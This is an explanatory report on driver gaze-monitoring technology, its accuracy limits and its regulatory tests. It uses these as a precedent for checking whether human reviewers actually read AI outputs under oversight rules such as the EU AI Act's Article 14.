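# Driver monitoring by gaze as a model for checking that human reviewers of AI attend to its outputs

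## What is driver monitoring, and what does it have to do with people who oversee AI?

A driver monitoring system (DMS) is equipment in a car that judges the driver's state, today mainly with a camera aimed at the face. Software estimates from the images where the driver is looking, and the car warns the driver if they look away from the road for too long. Carmakers fit these systems because many new cars steer and control their own speed for long stretches but still depend on a person to watch the road.

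People who supervise other kinds of automation have a similar job. A radiologist who confirms an AI system's reading of a brain scan and a recruiter who approves an AI-made shortlist both have to catch the errors of a system that is usually right. Their employers, and sometimes regulators, want evidence that they do this. Here, an overseer is any person responsible for supervising an automated system, and a reviewer is an overseer who checks AI outputs, usually on a screen, before they take effect. Driving is a useful precedent because carmakers already mass-produce cars that automatically check the driver's attention, and crash investigators have examined in detail cases in which the check failed.

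### The supervising driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0, a person does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does to keep a set distance from the car in front. Level 2, also called partial automation, controls both while the driver supervises throughout. From Level 3 upward, the system monitors the road itself while it is running. A Level 3 car may still need the driver to take over, a Level 4 car doesn't need that help in the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 car has no such limits. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for questions about attention, because below it the automation is safe only if someone is watching.

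Partial automation is now common in new cars. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, cites an industry survey of nine large carmakers. The survey found that 54% of their model-year 2023 vehicles had both lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which together make a Level 2 system. Tesla did not take part in the survey.

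The driver of such a car has to watch the surroundings, spot hazards, recognise when the automation is failing and take over, possibly without notice. Most of the time, the driver does almost nothing but must stay ready to act. According to the NTSB, decades of research in several industries have found people poorly suited to that kind of work. Some drivers let their minds wander because so little needs their attention. Others misuse the system on purpose, as in an earlier crash at Mountain View, California, where the driver was playing a game on a phone.

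Practice does not cure inattention and may make it worse. Drivers learn which stretches of road their car handles well, and they are tempted to stop supervising it there. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less because it usually works. A driver whose car has held its lane for months has good reason to expect that watching it will seldom reveal a problem.

### From the steering wheel to the camera

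Carmakers first monitored drivers' attention by checking that their hands were on the wheel. Electric power steering already contains a sensor for torque, the turning force on the wheel, so this check needed little new hardware. It also matched the owner's manuals, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. When the sensor registered no torque for a set time, the car displayed a message, then sounded chimes, and finally slowed to a stop. Tesla's Autopilot worked this way, as did Level 2 systems in models from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo.

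A crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 showed the weakness of the method. A Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot struck a semitrailer that was turning left across its path, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot could not reliably recognise crossing traffic, so avoiding the collision depended on the two drivers. In its 2017 report, the NTSB calculated from the sight lines that they could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. His last input was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact.

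The car recorded that Autopilot ran for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time, the sensor registered torque from the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about one per cent of the automated driving. The longest stretch without hands on the wheel lasted nearly six minutes. The car displayed its "Hold Steering Wheel" message seven times and went on to the first chime six times, and it detected his hands only after a warning. Since touching the wheel restarted the warning sequence, the driver could keep Autopilot running by holding the wheel for a few seconds after each warning.

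The 25 seconds record how long the sensor detected his hands on the wheel, not how long he paid attention. He could have watched the road for much of the trip with his hands in his lap and produced the same record. The NTSB did conclude that he was inattentive, based on his failure to react as well as the long hands-off periods, but it could not determine why. For a safety check, missing an inattentive driver is more dangerous than flagging an attentive one. The weight of resting hands was enough to register as torque, so a driver could have rested a hand on the wheel, read a phone for the entire trip and never received a warning. The investigators called steering torque a "poor surrogate means" of judging engagement because driving is a visual task and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking.

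The Williston car also allowed long periods without hands on the wheel. Above 45 mph, it gave the first warning after one to five minutes, depending on conditions. At lower speeds it gave no warning unless the car was taking a curve hard enough. The delay was easy to fix. Tesla shortened it later in 2016 and added a lockout that made automatic steering unavailable for up to an hour after three warnings. A United Nations regulation then in preparation called for a much earlier first warning, after 15 seconds. But a shorter delay only brings drivers' hands back sooner and doesn't make them look at the road. Drivers also continue to let go of the wheel. The NTSB cites a 2025 study of everyday driving by Mueller and others in which people using a hands-on Level 2 mode received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the agency's review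 of its investigations, describes steering-wheel monitoring as both the predominant method and an inadequate one.

A camera gives more direct evidence of whether a driver is attending. By 2017 Toyota had put eye tracking into some Lexus cars, and the 2018 Cadillac CT6 had a small camera on top of the steering column that used infrared light to track the driver's head position. Ford's later system, BlueCruise, uses both eye direction and head position. Gaze estimation means using camera images to compute the direction in which a person is looking, and a gaze check is an automatic test that uses this estimate to decide whether an overseer is attending. Cameras also let carmakers sell hands-free systems. In BlueCruise's hands-free mode, the driver has to touch the wheel only to start the system, and after that gaze is the only continuing check on engagement. The European Union has required distraction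 warning systems that monitor gaze in new models since 2024, and in all new vehicles from July 2026.

### The reviewer of AI outputs

The vocabulary of AI oversight is less settled than that of driving. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition developed in a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Neither a reviewer's presence nor the number of items they have processed makes oversight effective in itself.

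The definition covers more people than reviewers. It also includes a developer who tracks changes in a model's error rates over several weeks and a compliance officer who can order retraining. Gaube and colleagues place these in separate layers from "real-time" oversight, where someone can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. Real-time oversight is the kind that resembles the driver's task, and an attention check has most to offer there because the reviewer has a specific output to look at and a deadline for looking at it.

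Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

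Under Article 14, overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the law calls automation bias. A reviewer with this bias may accept the system's recommendations without adequate checking. They can read a wrong output from beginning to end and still approve it, because they have substituted the system's answer for their own judgment.

People can be aware of a bias and still be affected by it, and Article 14 prescribes no test of whether a given person examined a given output. Its most concrete safeguard concerns remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it (with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum). If neither of them examines the match properly, the second confirmation adds no safety. How authorities will test compliance is still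 undecided. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works in practice.

A log of approvals would probably satisfy a checklist, and most organisations can easily produce one. But the log only records that someone using a certain account pressed a button at a certain time. The entry is the same whether the reviewer read the output carefully, glanced at the first line, or clicked while talking to a colleague. The decisions also reveal little when the AI system is good, and the better the system, the longer it takes to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who never reads. Suppose the system is right 97% of the time and a reviewer handles 30 items a day. A perfect reviewer rejects the errors and approves everything else, while a reviewer who never reads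 anything approves all 30. If errors are independent, about 40% of days have none (0.97 to the power of 30), and on those days the two reviewers make identical decisions.

Workplaces can push people to approve AI outputs without reading them. The obstacles to oversight that Gaube and colleagues list include productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs over critical engagement. They also warn of an illusion of human control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Like the steering wheel at Williston, the approval button registers a small physical act that an attentive person would perform anyway but an inattentive person can perform just as easily.

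### Five links between a person and a prevented error

To stop an error, an overseer must first be present, then look at the right place, notice what is wrong, judge it correctly and be able to intervene. The table gives an example of each for a driver and for a reviewer.

| Link | Supervising driver | Reviewer of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Present | In the driver's seat and awake | At the screen with the item open |
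| Looking at the right place | Eyes on the road ahead | Eyes on the output and on the evidence needed to judge it |
| Noticing | Registers a stopped car in the lane | Registers a drug dose that does not fit the patient |
| Judging correctly | Realises that the automation is not going to brake | Concludes that the dose is a mistake and not an unusual but sound choice |
| Able to intervene | Has the time and room to brake or steer | Has the time, the authority and a working control to reject the output |

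The later links follow the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for successful oversight. In their framework, people who monitor must detect the relevant cues and interpret them correctly, and to intervene they need the capacity to act and a workable action to take. They also require that the information be available. This condition is easy to forget when thinking about cars, because a driver who looks through the windscreen will usually find any hazard there. A reviewer may study the screen with complete concentration and still be unable to find an error, because the document that would expose it is in another system.

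Steering torque and logged approvals give evidence of presence and little else. A gaze check directly measures only the second link, whether the person is looking at the right place. It also gives some evidence of presence, since the camera has to find a face before it can estimate gaze. Noticing and judgment must still be inferred, and the check can't measure the ability to intervene at all. A gaze check can therefore pick up complacency in a driver, whose eyes tend to leave the road, but it may miss bias in a reviewer, who may be looking straight at the faulty output.

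A failed gaze check is more informative than a passed one. Someone whose eyes never rested on an output almost certainly did not read it, unless they had it on paper or listened to it through a screen reader. A pass is much weaker evidence of attention. People can look directly at something and fail to notice it, and in two fatal crashes in 2024 Ford's gaze check gave no warning in the last five seconds, although neither driver reacted to the stopped cars ahead.

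## How does a camera work out where a person is looking?

A camera on the steering column records a flat picture of the driver's face. To judge attention, software has to compute the direction of gaze in three dimensions and then determine which part of the car or the road lies in that direction. Most systems find the face, calculate how the head is turned, examine the eyes, combine head and eyes into a line of gaze, and match that line to a region such as the windscreen, in roughly that order. An early mistake carries through to the result.

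### From a face to a line of gaze

The camera must work at night without dazzling the driver, so many driver monitoring cameras record near-infrared light, which people can't see, and small infrared lamps near the lens light the face. Camera positions vary. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *What Do You See in Vehicle?*, placed theirs behind the steering wheel, while Rangesh, Zhang and Trivedi (2020), in *Gaze Preserving CycleGANs for Eyeglass Removal & Persistent Gaze Estimation*, mounted theirs next to the rear-view mirror.

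Software first finds the face and marks its landmarks, which are recognisable points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. It uses these to compute the head pose, which consists of three numbers for the head's position and three for its orientation (how far it is turned sideways, tipped up or down, and tilted towards a shoulder). Cheng and colleagues obtain the head pose by moving and turning a three-dimensional model of a face until its features line up with the landmarks. They then use the position of the nose as the starting point for the line of gaze.

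The rest of the information comes from the eyes. An infrared lamp produces a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the image, but the reflection stays almost where it was because the cornea is roughly spherical. When the whole head shifts sideways, the pupil and the reflection move together, so the gap between them indicates how far the eye itself has turned.

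*Learning to Personalize in Appearance-Based Gaze Tracking* (Lindén, Sjöstrand and Proutiere, 2018) explains the geometry for the simplest arrangement, one camera with a lamp right beside it. Light that travels from the lamp to the cornea and straight back must have struck the surface head-on, so the centre of the corneal sphere lies directly behind the reflection. A line from that centre through the centre of the pupil gives the axis of the eye. To calculate it, the software needs the distance to the eye and the distance between the two centres. The second distance differs from person to person.

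The output is a gaze vector, an arrow that starts at the face and points in the direction the person is looking. It doesn't show how far away the person is looking, because the same arrow can pass through both a smear on the windscreen and a lorry a hundred yards ahead.

### Geometric models and neural networks

Engineers call this method model-based because it relies on an explicit model of the eye. The method needs little training data and can be very accurate, but its simplifying assumptions, such as that the pupil is a dark ellipse, fail when the eye looks unusual or the picture is poor. Model-based methods also need calibration for each person and special hardware such as infrared cameras and lamps, according to *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026).

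The alternative, appearance-based estimation, trains a neural network to predict the direction of gaze directly from an image. An ordinary colour camera is enough, although cars often use infrared ones. The network needs thousands of pictures of people whose true direction of gaze is known, and these are awkward to collect in a car. Cheng and colleagues stuck numbered targets on the windscreen, mirrors, speedometer and other parts of the interior. Their 125 participants looked at the targets one at a time, for three seconds each, and said each number aloud to confirm where they were looking. They went through the sequence once moving mainly their eyes, once turning their heads as well, and once however they liked.

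The camera pointed at the driver, so the targets were outside its view. To locate them, the team temporarily installed a second camera facing the other way and put a transparent chessboard between the two. Each camera photographed one side of the board, which let the team calculate the cameras' relative positions. The resulting dataset had 44,705 images with known gaze directions. On people it had not been trained on, the team's best network had a mean angular error (the angle between the estimated and true gaze directions) of 6.71°.

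Early networks used pictures of the eyes alone. *GazeShift* (2026) credits Zhang and others with showing that full-face images could work better, after which most networks for cameras at a distance used faces. A face also shows how the head is turned, and the same picture of an eye can correspond to different gaze directions depending on the head's angle.

Giving the network the head pose as a separate input improves its accuracy further. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, compared otherwise identical networks with and without this input. Head pose reduced the mean error from 4.62° to 4.23° on new images from the collection used for training, and from 9.10° to 6.93° on a different collection. The second result is more relevant to carmakers because their customers are not in the training data.

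The two approaches overlap in practice. Cheng and colleagues use a geometric face model to prepare images for their network. Lindén and colleagues built a network that matches model-based trackers on sharp infrared images, and it also needs personal calibration to reach its best accuracy because of the anatomy of the eye.

### Calibrating without the driver's help

The eye's optical axis is the line through the centre of the pupil and the centre of the cornea's curvature. The fovea, the small area of the retina with the sharpest vision, sits slightly off this line, so the true line of sight, called the visual axis, runs at an angle to the optical axis. *A Review and Analysis of Eye-Gaze Estimation Systems, Algorithms and Performance Evaluation* (2017) puts the angle at around 5° and notes that it differs between people. A camera can locate the pupil and the cornea, but it cannot directly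 measure where the fovea is.

Laboratories solve this by asking people to look at dots in known positions and correcting the estimates to match. Lindén and colleagues found that three numbers per eye were enough. In the geometric model, two shift the estimate sideways and vertically to account for the fovea's position. The third is the distance between the centres of the cornea and the pupil, which scales the estimated movement. In tests on 200 people sitting about 65 cm from the camera, calibration with a grid of nine dots reduced the mean error from 1.85° to 0.79°.

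The uncalibrated result matters more for cars, because few drivers would stare at a row of dots before every trip. For a new person, the system assumed an average eye, using the one set of numbers that best fitted everyone in its training data. Its error was still under 2° in good conditions. Calibration also helped least on the collection with the worst images, because blur and noise there outweighed the differences between people's eyes. A carmaker with a mediocre camera would therefore gain less from calibrating it to each driver.

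A car could also calibrate itself during the drive. Drivers look straight ahead much of the time, so software could treat the most common direction of gaze as the direction of the road. This would correct the two shifts but not the stretch, which would require a second known target, such as a mirror the driver checks regularly. Another method gives a network paired images of the face and the road and has it estimate the driver's position relative to the cameras, which changes whenever someone adjusts the seat.

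Self-calibration from habit depends on the driver looking where drivers normally look. Someone who spent the first ten minutes of a trip reading a phone propped above the dashboard could shift what the system treats as straight ahead. Laboratory calibration avoids this problem because the experimenter knows where the dots are.

Published accuracy figures often come from systems given more calibration data than they would get in a car. In a simulator, Cao and colleagues calibrated their system for each participant with 25 dots. For recordings of real driving, they calibrated it on 30% of the frames from each recording, using true gaze points from eye-tracking glasses that the drivers wore. They state that the results measure performance after this calibration, not performance on drivers new to the system.

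### Owls and lizards

People differ in how much they turn their head and how much they move their eyes when they look at something. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, distinguishes two movements in its test rules. In an owl movement, a driver looks away from the road mainly by turning the head, and the eyes follow. In a lizard movement, as Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2025) defines it, the driver mainly moves the eyes and keeps the face pointing forward. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025) still lets test drivers turn their heads slightly during a lizard movement if the target is far from the road ahead, such as a passenger's face.

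A system that tracks only the head can detect head turns but will miss most glances made mainly with the eyes. This is a serious gap because Cheng and colleagues observed that people preferred to move their eyes, not their heads, to look at targets within about 20° of straight ahead. *Driver Visual Attention Estimation using Head Pose and Eye Appearance Information*, by Jha, Al-Dhahir and Busso, describes a simulator study by Talamonti and others in which drivers hardly moved their heads to look at the odometer or the rear-view mirror but turned them more for the centre console and the left mirror. A driver reading the instrument display therefore has much the same head pose as one watching the road.

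A system can judge where a person is looking much more accurately when it uses the eyes as well as head pose. Jha and colleagues report that a system by Tawari and others picked the correct region for 79.8% of images from head pose alone and for 94.9% when it also used the eyes.

The benefit of tracking the eyes as well as the head varies between drivers. *Owl and Lizard* (Fridman and others, 2015) scored drivers on "owlness", meaning how much they relied on head movement to complete a glance. Adding eye data improved classification considerably for drivers with low scores, but only a little for those with high scores. The average accuracy of a head-only system can therefore hide consistently poor results for some drivers.

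The difference matters even in cars with good eye tracking, because sunglasses, reflections on ordinary glasses or a hand in front of the face can block the camera's view of the eyes. Rangesh and colleagues cite earlier systems that used head pose instead when glasses made the eye measurements unreliable. Euro NCAP calls a system degraded when one of its parts becomes fully unavailable, and gives the example of a system that loses eye tracking and can no longer identify any lizard movements.

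This fallback is reasonable, since the alternatives are to warn a driver who may be attentive or to stop checking. But it makes the check weaker while it still appears to be working. A driver who looks down at a phone without moving their head would pass, so a record of "no distraction detected" is hard to interpret unless it also shows whether the camera could see the eyes.

### From an angle to a place in the car

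*A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (Sharma and Chakraborty, 2023) describes three forms in which software can report gaze. The first is a direction or the point where it meets a surface, the second is the object at that point, and the third is a gaze zone, one of a fixed set of regions in and around the car. Zones have been the most common choice for cameras mounted in the car. Rangesh and colleagues use seven, including the speedometer, the radio and a combined category for closed eyes and looking at the lap. Ford's zones include the windscreen, the instrument cluster, the upper and lower centre console, the front side windows and the footwells. The NTSB notes that only the windscreen counts as attentive.

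A system can assign a zone by extending the gaze vector until it hits something in a three-dimensional model of the car's interior, or it can use a network trained to predict the zone directly from the image. Cheng and colleagues combined the two approaches. Instead of modeling each car, they calculated where the line of gaze crosses three imaginary planes. Their system identified the correct zone 75.3% of the time from the crossing points alone, 79.4% from the image alone, and 81.8% from both.

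How much an angular error matters depends on the distance to whatever the person is looking at. For a surface that faces the viewer squarely, the size of the error on that surface is:

error = distance × tan(angle)

The NTSB used this relation when it examined the Ford system after the two fatal crashes in 2024. The camera had a maximum error of 4.1°, and the test driver's eyes were 36 inches from the lower border of the windscreen zone, so the largest error at that border was 36 × tan 4.1°, or about 2.6 inches (6.6 cm). Investigators placed four markers about that far, or slightly farther, above and below the border to see whether the system would confuse the two sides. The driver looked at each marker three times, once without a phone and twice while holding one. The system identified the correct side in 11 of the 12 cases. In the other, the driver had to move his head a lot to see past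 the phone, and the system switched back and forth between zones.

The example shows why errors matter less when zones are large. If the driver looks at the middle of the windscreen, an estimate 2.6 inches off still lands on the windscreen. Only a gaze near a border can be assigned to the wrong zone. The phone in the NTSB's test was 3 inches wide, so the same error could put the estimate beyond its edge even if someone looked at its centre. A line of text on a reviewer's screen is a far smaller target.

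The error in feet also grows with distance. At about 170 feet, an error of 4.1° is 12 feet, the width of a traffic lane at the site of the San Antonio crash. A camera with that error can show that a driver is facing the road, but it can't reliably show which lane they are looking at, let alone whether they are looking at the stopped car in it.

Some researchers do try to identify the object. Cao and colleagues match the line of gaze to the view from a road-facing camera, and when several objects are close together, their system gives more weight to the kinds that drivers usually look at. A person has a weight of 1.5, a car 1.4 and the sky 0.5. In recordings of real driving, the system identified the correct target for 79.9% of the glances at road users, signs and traffic lights. These weights make sense for guessing what a typical driver is looking at, but they are a poor basis for checking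 attention, because in a doubtful case the system tends to record that the driver looked at the pedestrian when a safety check is supposed to establish whether they did.

Jha and colleagues handle uncertainty more openly. Their system produces a map of probabilities, in which the likely area is small when the estimate is more certain and broad when it is less so. Areas given a 75% chance of containing the target contained it 92.5% of the time, so the maps overstated the uncertainty. A gaze check could withhold judgment when the likely area on such a map covers both the road and the dashboard.

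Even with better angular accuracy, a system could still confuse two things that lie along the same line of gaze. In the NTSB's test, the driver also looked directly at the phone while holding it in front of him, in line with the road. The system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

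## How accurate is gaze estimation with moving heads, changing light and eyewear?

In recent studies, software estimated gaze direction with an average error of about 5° to 7° for drivers who were not in its training data. In the better systems, ordinary glasses or daylight add at most about 1° to the error. Dark sunglasses more than double it, and a large turn of the head can hide the eyes from the camera.

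### Where the figures come from

Many of these figures come from IVGaze, a collection of infrared images of 125 people whom Cheng and colleagues asked to look at numbered targets inside a car. Researchers train a network on two thirds of the people, test it on the rest, and repeat this until everyone has been in the test group. In *LISA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer network on the same images and reported a mean error of 7.05°, along with how widely the errors spread. The strongest network from Cheng and colleagues had already reached 6.71°, but Ma, Yang and colleagues leave it out of their comparison and call their own result the best so far. The newer network's error was 5.39° on Look Both Ways, a second collection that covers 28 people.

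People look at a sticker on request differently from how they glance at something in traffic. Jha and colleagues note that gaze patterns change between driving and sitting in a parked car, where glancing is people's only task and they have more time for it. Some newer datasets therefore record real driving. The one described in *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) has 373,488 pairs of face and road images from 35 drivers, who each drove for about an hour.

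On the road, it is harder to establish where the driver was looking. Researchers often have drivers wear eye-tracking glasses and treat the output as the truth, as in Look Both Ways. Engel and Flohr (2026), in *From Laboratory to Road*, tested that assumption with one driver, who looked at the number plates of other cars and said aloud which car they had chosen. Over 41 scenes, the glasses were off by 4.58° on average. Most of this error was a constant offset caused by how the glasses sat on the face, and a correction measured indoors reduced the error to 1.10°. However, the offset changed between sessions, so a single correction would not last. If the glasses used for Look Both Ways had a similar offset, part of the 5.39° error on that dataset may come from the glasses rather than the network.

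### Moving heads

When a driver turns away from the camera, the nose hides the far eye and the near eye appears narrower. Software that crops each eye from the image may then have only one eye to work with. Cheng and colleagues give this as a reason for using the whole face, although the eyes then fill only a small part of an often low-resolution image.

The angle of the head makes little difference to accuracy as long as the camera can see the face. Cheng and colleagues grouped their images by how far the head was turned from the frontal direction, up to 80°, and the mean error of their networks varied by no more than 1° between groups. But they calculated the true gaze direction from the position of the nose, so they could include an image only if software had found the face. The result therefore doesn't cover moments when a system fails to detect the driver's face.

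For *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human–Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts*, Shabani and Farhani (2026) recorded ten people driving for a total of 10.5 hours with a tracker on the windscreen. The drivers also wore eye-tracking glasses, which kept recording when the windscreen tracker failed. The windscreen tracker lost the driver's head for 8.5% of the time, or about 54 minutes. Many of the gaps came during shoulder checks, mirror glances and looks around an intersection, which are all part of careful driving. Another tracker, or a second camera at a different angle, might lose the head less often.

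The researchers then tried to estimate gaze direction during the gaps in tracking. Assuming that the driver kept looking in the last known direction gave a typical error of 22.2°. A network that used the previous two seconds of tracking and a live view of the road reduced this to 10.5°. However, the live view came from a camera on the driver's glasses, so it turned with the head and gave the network some information about where the driver was looking. When the researchers froze the view at the moment tracking was lost, the error rose to 12.9°. They expect the error with a camera fixed to the car to fall between these two results.

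Even when the camera sees the face, a test can make the head easier to track than it would be in a customer's car. Jha and colleagues used recordings of 59 people, described in Jha (2022), for their probability maps of gaze. A device with visual markers tracked each person's head, and the maps used its measurements of head pose. An ordinary car has to estimate head pose from the face, so errors in that estimate would add to those Jha and colleagues reported.

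### Changing light

A camera in a dark cabin receives too little light to show the eyes clearly. Direct sunlight, which contains infrared as well as visible light, can make pixels in part of the sensor reach their maximum value, leaving a white patch without detail. Low sun from one side can overexpose half the face while the other half stays in shadow.

The infrared lamps near the camera help with both problems. According to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026), they typically emit very short, intense flashes in time with the shutter. A short exposure lets in little sunlight compared with the light from the flash. Sensors respond better at 850 nanometres than at 940, but the lamps glow faintly red at 850 and are invisible to people at 940.

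Bright light also shrinks the pupil, which can shift its centre slightly, and a tracker may register this shift as an eye movement. In their indoor tests, Engel and Flohr found that changes in brightness increased the scatter of the estimates by 40–50%. The scatter was only about 0.3° to begin with, so the increase was small compared with the constant offset of about 4°.

In a car, Ma and colleagues measured a mean error of 7.12° outdoors and 6.06° in a garage, which suggests that daylight adds about a degree of error. The outdoor images were taken between 9 am and 7 pm, so we can infer little from them about driving at night. Cañas, Diez and colleagues (2025) included low light in *Occlusion-aware Driver Monitoring System using the Driver Monitoring Dataset*. They trained separate algorithms on colour and infrared images from a collection of 37 drivers that Ortega, Köse and colleagues (2020)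 had recorded for *DMD*. The colour versions performed better, but carmakers still need infrared for dark cabins.

### Glasses, sunglasses and masks

The lamps that light the face also reflect off glasses. These reflections can cover the pupil, or software can mistake them for the reflection from the cornea. Thick frames may hide the corners of the eyes. Sunglasses that block infrared appear to the camera as two dark patches. A person can't reliably identify these sunglasses by how dark they look, because some lenses that block most visible light let infrared through.

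Glasses were still an obstacle to gaze estimation in 2020, so Rangesh, Zhang and Trivedi trained a network to remove them from images of the driver's face before a second network estimated the gaze zone. They designed the first network to remove the frames and glare without changing the direction of gaze. This is reasonable when the eyes are partly visible. If glare covers the whole pupil, however, the network has to generate the missing part, and the resulting image may look convincing without showing where the driver was looking.

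More recent networks handle ordinary glasses without this step. The table gives mean errors on IVGaze for Cheng and colleagues' best network and Ma and colleagues' network.

| Images | Cheng and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.71° | 7.05° |
| Without glasses | 6.63° | 6.76° |
| With glasses | 6.77° | 7.20° |
| Without mask | 6.57° | 6.92° |
| With mask | 7.44° | 7.54° |
| With sunglasses | 16.41° | not reported |

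Glasses added only 0.14° to the error of the best network, but about 2° to that of an older network that was much less accurate overall. Cheng and colleagues explain that most lenses are transparent, so a good network can still find the eyes behind them. Masks reduced accuracy more than glasses did, even though they leave the eyes uncovered, because they hide features that show how the head is turned.

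All eight networks that Cheng and colleagues tested had mean errors between 15° and 21° when participants wore sunglasses. Only a few participants wore them, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop in accuracy is too large and consistent to be chance. The networks were probably relying mostly on the direction of the head. In the car that the NTSB tested, the driver's eyes were 36 inches from the lower edge of the windscreen. An error of 16.4° would misplace the driver's gaze by almost 11 inches at that edge, so the system could easily confuse the road with the instrument panel.

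### What official tests demand

Euro NCAP's safety ratings include points for driver monitoring. To be eligible, a system must keep working under some of the variations listed in Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). Under others it may stop working, as long as the car notifies the driver.

| Variation | System must work | System may stop if the car tells the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Light | From 1 lux (night) to 100,000 lux (bright daylight) | |
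| Eyewear | Lenses that pass more than 70% of the camera's light, including those with thick rims | Sunglasses that pass less than 15% |
| Face and hair | Short and long beards, face masks | Hats and caps, a fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash make-up |
| Hands | | One hand on top of the steering wheel |
| Driver | Ages 16 to 80, both sexes, small women to large men, all skin types, eyelid openings of 6 to 12 mm | |
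| Behaviour | Talking | |

The percentages for lenses refer to light at the camera's wavelength. The list has no entry for lenses that pass between 15% and 70% of that light, which might be enough for a system to produce an estimate but not a good one. For eating, laughing, singing, smoking, sneezing and rubbing the eyes, manufacturers only have to describe the effect on the system.

Much of the evidence comes from a dossier that the manufacturer supplies and Euro NCAP's laboratories check with a sample of tests. In each warning or intervention test, the driver wears an accessory drawn at random from a baseball cap, a close-fitting hat, a face mask and dark sunglasses, which makes it hard to pass with a system tuned only for bare faces. But Euro NCAP tells laboratories not to drive towards or away from direct sunlight, so the tests leave out one of the hardest conditions for a camera.

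The compulsory test for selling a new model in the EU is easier. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require only one test driver, who wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair apart from eyebrows, unless the manufacturer chooses to allow these. The test covers day and night, but the setup should minimise the effects of sunlight. Manufacturers must also submit evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population, although only within limits they declare themselves.

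The test driver looks at up to 14 kinds of places, such as a knee, the glovebox and the central display, at two speeds. If the system misses a look, the laboratory repeats it up to twice, and the system fails only if it misses both repeats. A system that misses one look in five at random has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of missing three in a row, so it would still pass all 28 tests about 80% of the time. Real misses tend to cluster on the places that are hardest to detect, which would make failure more likely. Still, a system can pass while missing a fair number of looks, even when the driver's face is unobstructed.

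### Differences between people

Physical differences between people could affect accuracy. A narrow eyelid opening can cover part of the pupil and shift its apparent centre. In someone with strabismus, the two eyes point in different directions, so a system that averages those directions may report one that neither eye is looking in. Skin tone affects the contrast between the eyes and the face. Infrared should reduce that effect because melanin absorbs less infrared than visible light, but a network trained mainly on pale faces could still do worse on darker ones.

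The IVGaze studies give little information about the size of these effects. Cheng and colleagues recruited 85 men and 40 women aged 20 to 50, so their sample excludes older drivers, who are more likely to have drooping eyelids or to have had cataract surgery. Neither they nor Ma and colleagues report errors separately by skin tone, eyelid opening or eye condition. Ma and colleagues describe their network as unbiased across individuals because a plot of its internal features has a similar pattern for each person. This is weak evidence, since the pattern could look the same even if the errors were consistently larger for one group.

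Euro NCAP requires systems to work for all six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from the palest skin to the darkest. But for tests of distraction detection, its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests only two people for each pair of skin types and one for each of three ranges of eyelid opening. If the system performs badly for the only person with narrow eyes, nobody can tell whether the cause is the eyelids or something else about that person. The list of drivers in Euro NCAP's protocol does not mention eye conditions.

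### Why the average hides the worst cases

Individual errors vary widely around the mean of about 7°. The best network from Cheng and colleagues was within 2° of the true direction for 22% of images and within 6° for half. For nearly a third, it was off by 8° or more, which is at least 5 inches at a distance of 36 inches. Two of the other networks had almost identical mean errors, 7.04° and 7.06°, but one was within 2° for 17.6% of images and the other for 11.7%.

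The mean error also depends on which images researchers include. Suppose that 1% of them show sunglasses, with an error of 16.4°, and the rest have an error of 6.6°. The overall mean is 6.7°, only 0.1° higher than without the sunglasses images, although a driver who wears sunglasses every day gets the larger error on every trip.

Ordinary driving produces a similar imbalance, because people mostly look ahead. In 30 minutes of driving, Engel and Flohr found about 80% of gaze within 20° to either side of the centre of the view and no more than 20° above it. Ma and colleagues found consistently low errors in a central range of directions, where they also had most of their images. An average over a normal drive therefore mainly measures how well a system recognises someone who is watching the road. A gaze check has to catch looks into the lap or the footwell, which are less common and further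 from the centre.

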